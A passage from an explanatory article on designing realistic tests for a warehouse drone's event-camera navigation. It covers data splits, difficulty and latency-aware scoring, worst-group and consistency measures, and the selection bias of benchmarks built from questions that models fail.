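Blind-spot mass also limits overall accuracy, as the share of noisy input did in the earlier mixture example. If the drone keeps track of its position in 95% of well-covered stretches and 60% of the others, a blind-spot mass of 30% lowers its overall success rate to 84.5%.

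Blind-spot mass depends heavily on how finely the developers divide the conditions. Pal and colleagues began with 14 activities from two people in PAMAP2, the body-sensor dataset. Dividing these by sensor tilt gave 44 conditions, and dividing them again by movement intensity gave 78. Blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. With a still finer division of another wearable dataset, it reached 95% at a threshold of five. It was also 95% for 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis, and Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence of a general problem. But blind-spot mass approaches 100% for any dataset if the categories are fine enough, so the match may only reflect their choice of categories. The measure is more useful for comparing two datasets under one fixed list of conditions, or for deciding what to record next.

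The examples must also come from real use. Two hundred stretches of flight from a laboratory arena would show only how well the data cover flying in that arena. The examples should be roughly independent too, because neighbouring stretches of one flight usually share the same light and surroundings.

### Splitting by place, device, person and time

A test set should contain new examples of whatever will be new in use. For a warehouse drone sold to new customers, that means new warehouses, new camera units and later dates. If people will sometimes steer the drone, the test also needs new pilots. A drone that will only work in one building can train there, and its test needs only later flights.

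Suppose the developers record the same amount of footage with each of four cameras in each of five warehouses, then hold out one warehouse and one camera. This divides the recordings into four parts.

| Flights | Share of recordings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar warehouses, familiar cameras | 60% | Training and tuning, with some whole flights kept back as a baseline |
| New warehouse, familiar cameras | 15% | Measures the effect of a new place |
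| Familiar warehouses, new camera | 20% | Measures the effect of a new device |
| New warehouse, new camera | 5% | Estimates performance for a new customer |

Comparing the parts shows which change lowers the score most, and this is hard to guess in advance. In the disused mines, for example, testing on a new person lowered the score far more than testing on a new phone. One warehouse may be unusually easy, so the developers should repeat the procedure, holding out each warehouse in turn.

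Evaluators need to split the recordings into training and test sets before cutting them into windows, or overlapping windows will put some of the same data in both sets. They should also visit each warehouse more than once. If they record one building only in summer and another only in winter, no later split can separate the effect of the building from the effect of the season. The wind-tunnel dataset has a similar problem with gas and date.

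### Measuring difficulty

Dataset makers often describe recordings as fast or challenging without measuring either. For EvSLAM, Zhong and colleagues scored each recording by its optical flow relative to the image size, so the score rises as the view moves faster. A drone circling at up to 8.6 metres per second scored 0.386. Another never exceeded about 1 metre per second but spun at up to 3.3 radians (about half a turn) per second, and scored 0.721.

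A drone flying at 8.6 metres per second without spinning would have to pass objects only 2.6 metres away to match that rate. A test that ranked flights by speed would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

The gyroscope measures rotation directly and works in the dark, where optical flow calculated from blurred frames becomes unreliable. Chen and colleagues used one to sort the DarkShake-DVS clips by how much the camera shook. However, a gyroscope does not detect the fast image motion that occurs when a drone flies straight along a shelf, so the developers should measure both rotation and optical flow.

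Neither measure accounts for light. The figure-eight flights in EvSLAM had almost the same flow score in ordinary light (0.269) and difficult light (0.263), but the error of the event-only program SDEVO more than doubled in difficult light. The developers would therefore also need to log the light level and the rate of background activity.

Evaluators can report results by level of difficulty. *EVREAL* (Ercan, Eker and colleagues, 2023) did this for programs that turn event-camera data into ordinary video. It divided the range of event rates into ten equal parts and averaged the error in each. A buyer who knows the usual event rate in a warehouse could look up the average error for the part containing that rate instead of relying on one overall average.

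### Finding out where the drone really was

To score the drone, the developers need its true position. Motion capture can measure this, but only inside an arena that lacks the long aisles, forklifts and real lighting. Ercan and colleagues describe a similar problem in video reconstruction. Scoring a reconstructed picture requires a clear reference picture, but ordinary cameras struggle to take one in darkness or during fast motion, the conditions in which event cameras are most useful.

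A surveyor's laser instrument can track a drone outside an arena. The makers of UZH-FPV, a dataset of flights by an expert racing pilot, used one that was accurate to within 1 millimetre in an aircraft hangar and on grassland. But *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Related Datasets* (2021) explains that the laser could lose the drone during aggressive manoeuvres, and that the makers published only complete recordings. The dataset therefore probably leaves out some of the most aggressive flights. The instrument also took only 20 readings per second, and a drone flying at 8.6 metres per second travels 43 centimetres between readings. According to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey since updated, the dataset gained flights at over 20 metres per second in 2024. The researchers went back to motion capture for those flights.

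Another option is to put a second sensor on the drone, such as a laser scanner, and calculate the reference path from its data. This works in a real warehouse, but the reference path is then also an estimate and has errors. Long aisles of identical shelves could cause errors in both the scanner's and the event camera's estimates in the same places, which would hide the drone's errors.

The developers could also measure the drone's true position for only part of the route. TUM-VIE, which includes outdoor recordings, has motion-capture positions for only part of its data. In a warehouse, the drone could take off from one surveyed mark and land on another. If its position estimate is 30 centimetres off after a 300-metre flight, it has drifted by 0.1% of the distance. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small final error does not prove that the estimate was accurate throughout.

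Antonini, Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *The Blackbird Dataset*, combined real movement and inertial readings with artificial images. They flew a drone 168 times under motion capture at up to 7 metres per second, then rendered what its cameras would have seen in five virtual environments. The same flights could therefore be used for many scenes, but the realism of the images was limited by the renderer.

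Sometimes rendering is the only practical option. *FlyingDrones* took the exact motion from a 3D model, on the judgment that people could not reliably mark the motion of every pixel in a drone only a few pixels wide.

Hand labelling works when a person can see the right answer. In *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024), labellers only had to decide whether a picture showed a person. New labels for some 70,000 validation and test images cost about $7,000, or ten cents each. About 2.2% of the labels were still wrong, compared with 7.8% in the previous standard dataset. A perfect model would score about 97.8% on the new test and 92.2% on the old one, so small differences between models near those scores mean little. People can't judge a drone's position to the centimetre from a picture, but they could work out which aisle it was in by reading the shelf labels in view.

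People can't label noise by eye, so benchmark makers add recorded noise to cleaned recordings. Shiba and colleagues suspect that the cleaning slightly disadvantages filters that rely on motion, because it removes some events along the path of a moving edge.

Another way around the problem is to use a score that needs no reference. E-MLB, a benchmark for noise filters, has 100 recordings at four brightness levels, set by darkening the lens by known amounts. It scores a filter by how much structure the remaining events have. In tests that Shiba and colleagues report, the EDnCNN filter came first or second at the three darkest night settings, but it reduced recognition accuracy in tests by Kowalczyk and colleagues. The data and settings differed, but apparently a filter can score well while deleting events that a later program needs. Ercan and colleagues' reference-free picture scores have a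 similar weakness, because a picture can look natural without showing what was there.

Each of these methods gives up some accuracy, some realism or some of the hardest cases. The warehouse developers would do best to combine two, using motion capture for detailed measurement and surveyed marks in several real warehouses. If a program does best in the motion-capture arena but drifts more than others between the marks, the warehouse result is the better guide to how it will perform in use.

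### Scoring the worst conditions

An average can hide the conditions in which the drone fails. Suppose it succeeds in 95% of slow flights in good light, 92% of fast flights in good light and 60% of fast flights in the dark, and that these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the test. The average is 92.8%, but the worst-group accuracy is 60%. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift released in 2021, scores models on its satellite-image task by their accuracy in the region of the world where they are least accurate.

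Separate scores can also show that an improvement does not extend to every group. Banbury and colleagues divided their test into 16 groups by lighting, distance, perceived age and other features. Models trained on their new dataset were up to 6.6% more accurate overall than models trained on the old one. They did as well or better in 13 groups but worse in the other three.

However, the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. If a test has 20 groups of 25 flights and the drone's true success rate is 90% in every group, there is an 87% chance that at least one group scores 80% or lower. The developers should therefore choose a few important groups before they see any results, and record enough flights in each.

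### Counting the delay

The drone keeps moving while a program calculates its position. *Hybrid Event–Frame Sensing for Human-Perceptual Imaging and Machine Vision* distinguishes sensor latency, the time a camera takes to produce its data, from decision latency, the time until a processed answer is ready. Decision latency matters more for robots, because they act on processed answers. An event camera that responds in a millisecond is little help if the program that processes its data takes a tenth of a second.

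Ordinary scoring compares each answer with the truth at the moment the data came in, so this delay doesn't affect the score. Latency-aware scoring compares the truth at each moment with the latest answer available then. *Bend the Clock* (2026) traces the method to research on object detection in ordinary video. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version for cars, in which the program must give answers at set times between camera frames.

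A short delay can greatly reduce a program's measured accuracy. Suppose a program draws a perfect box around an object that is 40 pixels wide and moving sideways at 400 pixels per second. If the box arrives 50 milliseconds late, it is 20 pixels behind the object. The drawn box and the correct box now share 20 of the 60 pixels of width they cover together, so the overlap has dropped from 100% to 33%.

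ispc-lab's *STARE* applies latency-aware scoring to event cameras. The researchers also made ESOT500, a dataset that gives the position of a moving object 500 times a second. They needed so many labels because sparse ones miss fast movement. An object that swings back and forth 20 times a second, for instance, would appear still in labels taken 20 times a second. When they counted the delay, the accuracy of tracking programs fell by more than 50%, and some fast programs overtook slower ones that had scored higher under the usual method.

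The result was checked with a robot that played ping-pong using an event camera. The best program, which was also fast, hit 7 of 20 balls, and a 55% increase in delay made the robot fail completely. With only 20 balls, the best program's true success rate could be from about 15% to 59%, so the experiment is better evidence that delay matters than of exactly how the programs rank.

Delay matters much less when processing is quick. *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* describes a detector for cars that combines ordinary frames with events. Its average precision fell by only 0.3 points, to 41.6 out of 100, when the researchers accounted for processing time. Each frame took 5 to 13 milliseconds to process, while frames arrived 50 milliseconds apart, and the detector could use later events to update its answers.

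A latency-aware score applies only to the computer used in the test, and ispc-lab found that accuracy fell on a slower graphics card and fell further when that card was also running other tasks. The developers should therefore run the test on the drone's own computer, with all its other programs running.

### Giving fast flight more weight

A drone's controls also need its velocity. Zhong and colleagues point out that standard scores treat all moments alike, so a program can do well by being accurate during the slow parts of a flight. They first calculate the relative error at each moment i:

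relative error = |estimated velocity − true velocity| / true speed.

They then add up the weights of the moments at which this error is below a chosen limit. The weight of each moment is its speed divided by the sum of all the speeds:

wᵢ = speedᵢ / (speed₁ + speed₂ + … + speedₙ).

Suppose the developers measure four moments of a flight and set the limit at 10%.

| True speed | Relative error | Within 10%? | Weight |
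|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 5% | Yes | 0.1 |
| 1 m/s | 5% | Yes | 0.1 |
| 1 m/s | 5% | Yes | 0.1 |
| 7 m/s | 40% | No | 0.7 |

Without weights, the program succeeds at three moments out of four, or 75%. With weights, its score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, or 30%. Zhong and colleagues repeat the calculation for a range of limits and use the area under the resulting curve as the overall score.

The weights also reduce the influence of moments when the drone is almost still. An error of 0.05 metres per second is 5% of a speed of 1 metre per second but 50% of a speed of 0.1 metres per second. This weighting suits a racing drone, but a stock-checking drone spends much of its time hovering beside shelves, where a small error could cause a collision. Its developers would need a separate score for slow flight.

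For robots that also rotate, Zhong and colleagues suggest weights based on √(v² + ω²), where v is the speed in metres per second and ω is the rotation rate in radians per second. This formula combines quantities with different units, so measuring speed in kilometres per hour would change the weights. Anyone who uses it should state the units and check whether the ranking depends on them.

### Requiring repeated success

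A warehouse owner needs a drone that completes the same round every day. If each flight succeeds 97% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of 16 successes in a row is 61%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models for this kind of consistency. The benchmark has 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

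If a model gives c correct answers in six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five correct answers, the ordinary accuracy is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the mistake, so the consistency is 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance of 16 correct answers in 16 tries.

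The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind it on single tries but 29 points behind on consistency. Misreading pictures caused 73% of wrong answers.

The family score depends heavily on the hardest question in each family, as well as on whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. Mistakes cluster on particular questions. If the five best models' mistakes had been independent, their average family score would have been about 60% instead of 86%. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

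People might not be more consistent. Individual volunteers, working without calculators or other tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. They tried each question once and did not see the variants, so Kelly and colleagues have no consistency score for people. If people's mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time.

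The drone's developers could use the same design. They would fly each route several times, then fly it again after changing something small, such as the height, the direction or the position of a lamp. They would count the route as a success only if every flight succeeded. To find the cause of a low score, they would also need to report how many routes failed every time and how many failed only occasionally.

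### The bias of choosing items that models fail

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models failed it at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule to the variants, with two more models. This removes questions that are easy for every model but, as they acknowledge, it also means that the scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

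Some questions probably passed the filter by chance. Suppose each of the five models has a 5% chance of making a random error each time it answers an easy question. In 20 tries, the chance of at least one error is 64%, so most such questions would pass. Models would then appear to improve on the next test even if they hadn't changed, because the filter had kept questions they happened to get wrong.

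The choice of models for the filter can also affect the ranking. Three of its seven models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, the filtered questions expose Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses more than OpenAI's. OpenAI's newer models took four of the top six places. They may be better, particularly at reading pictures, but the filter could have contributed to their lead. Nearly all the models tested came out after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting the questions, which reduces the bias but does not remove it if a company's successive models share weaknesses.

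The same would happen if the drone's developers kept only the routes on which their current program fails. Those routes would be useful for finding faults, but a rival program with different weaknesses would look better on them than it is. The developers need a second set of routes, chosen at random from ordinary work, to estimate the failure rate in use and to compare programs fairly.

### Harder is not always more realistic

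A test can be very hard without resembling real use. Zhong and colleagues criticise earlier datasets for relying on cameras that people shook by hand, a movement they consider unlikely on a mobile robot. Yet in some of their own recordings, a robot arm shakes the cameras back and forth. Like artificial corruption, such recordings can show where a program fails, but not how often it will fail in real use.

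Suppose the drone succeeds in 95% of ordinary flights, 90% of fast flights and 40% of fast flights in the dark. A test with equal numbers of each would give it 75%. If the flight logs show that these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of its work, the expected success rate is

0.90 × 95 + 0.09 × 90 + 0.01 × 40 = 94%.

The harder test would understate the drone's performance by 19 points. The developers can still record many dark flights to get a precise score in that condition, as long as they weight each condition by its share in the logs when they calculate the average. They should also report the 40%, because one dark flight in a hundred may be too many if people are working below.

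### Cost, repeatability and tuning

Realistic tests cost more than controlled ones, such as tests on a monitor in a cupboard, but the test set is a good place to spend money. Banbury and colleagues spent $7,000 on validation and test images, and they estimate that correcting the labels of their roughly six million training images by hand would cost $600,000. A team with a small budget can train on cheap, imperfect data and reserve careful measurement for the test set.

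The developers can test every program on the same recorded flight, even if nobody could stage that flight again. However, a recording can't show what happens when a program steers. If the drone misjudges its position and turns too early, its camera films a different aisle from the one in the recording. Live flights do show these effects, but no two are identical, so each program needs many flights. The developers could use recordings to narrow the choice to two or three programs, then fly those in random order on the same days.

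Developers can tune their models to any public test set, so Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private, running the private tests themselves. They kept each family of questions together, so no private question has a close variant among the public ones. Models rank in almost the same order on the public questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.97. Outsiders can therefore develop their models on the public questions and have them checked on the private ones.

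Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outside researchers can't inspect the private questions. In their own review, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families for reasons such as ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers, and some faults may remain. A private test can also become less useful over time, because developers learn something about it from every published score.

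New test data help with both problems. The warehouse developers could record flights in a new building each year, score that year's programs on the recordings, and then publish them so others can check the labels. Scores from different years would not be directly comparable, since one building may be harder than another. Running a few older programs, unchanged, on each new set would show how much of a change in scores comes from the building.
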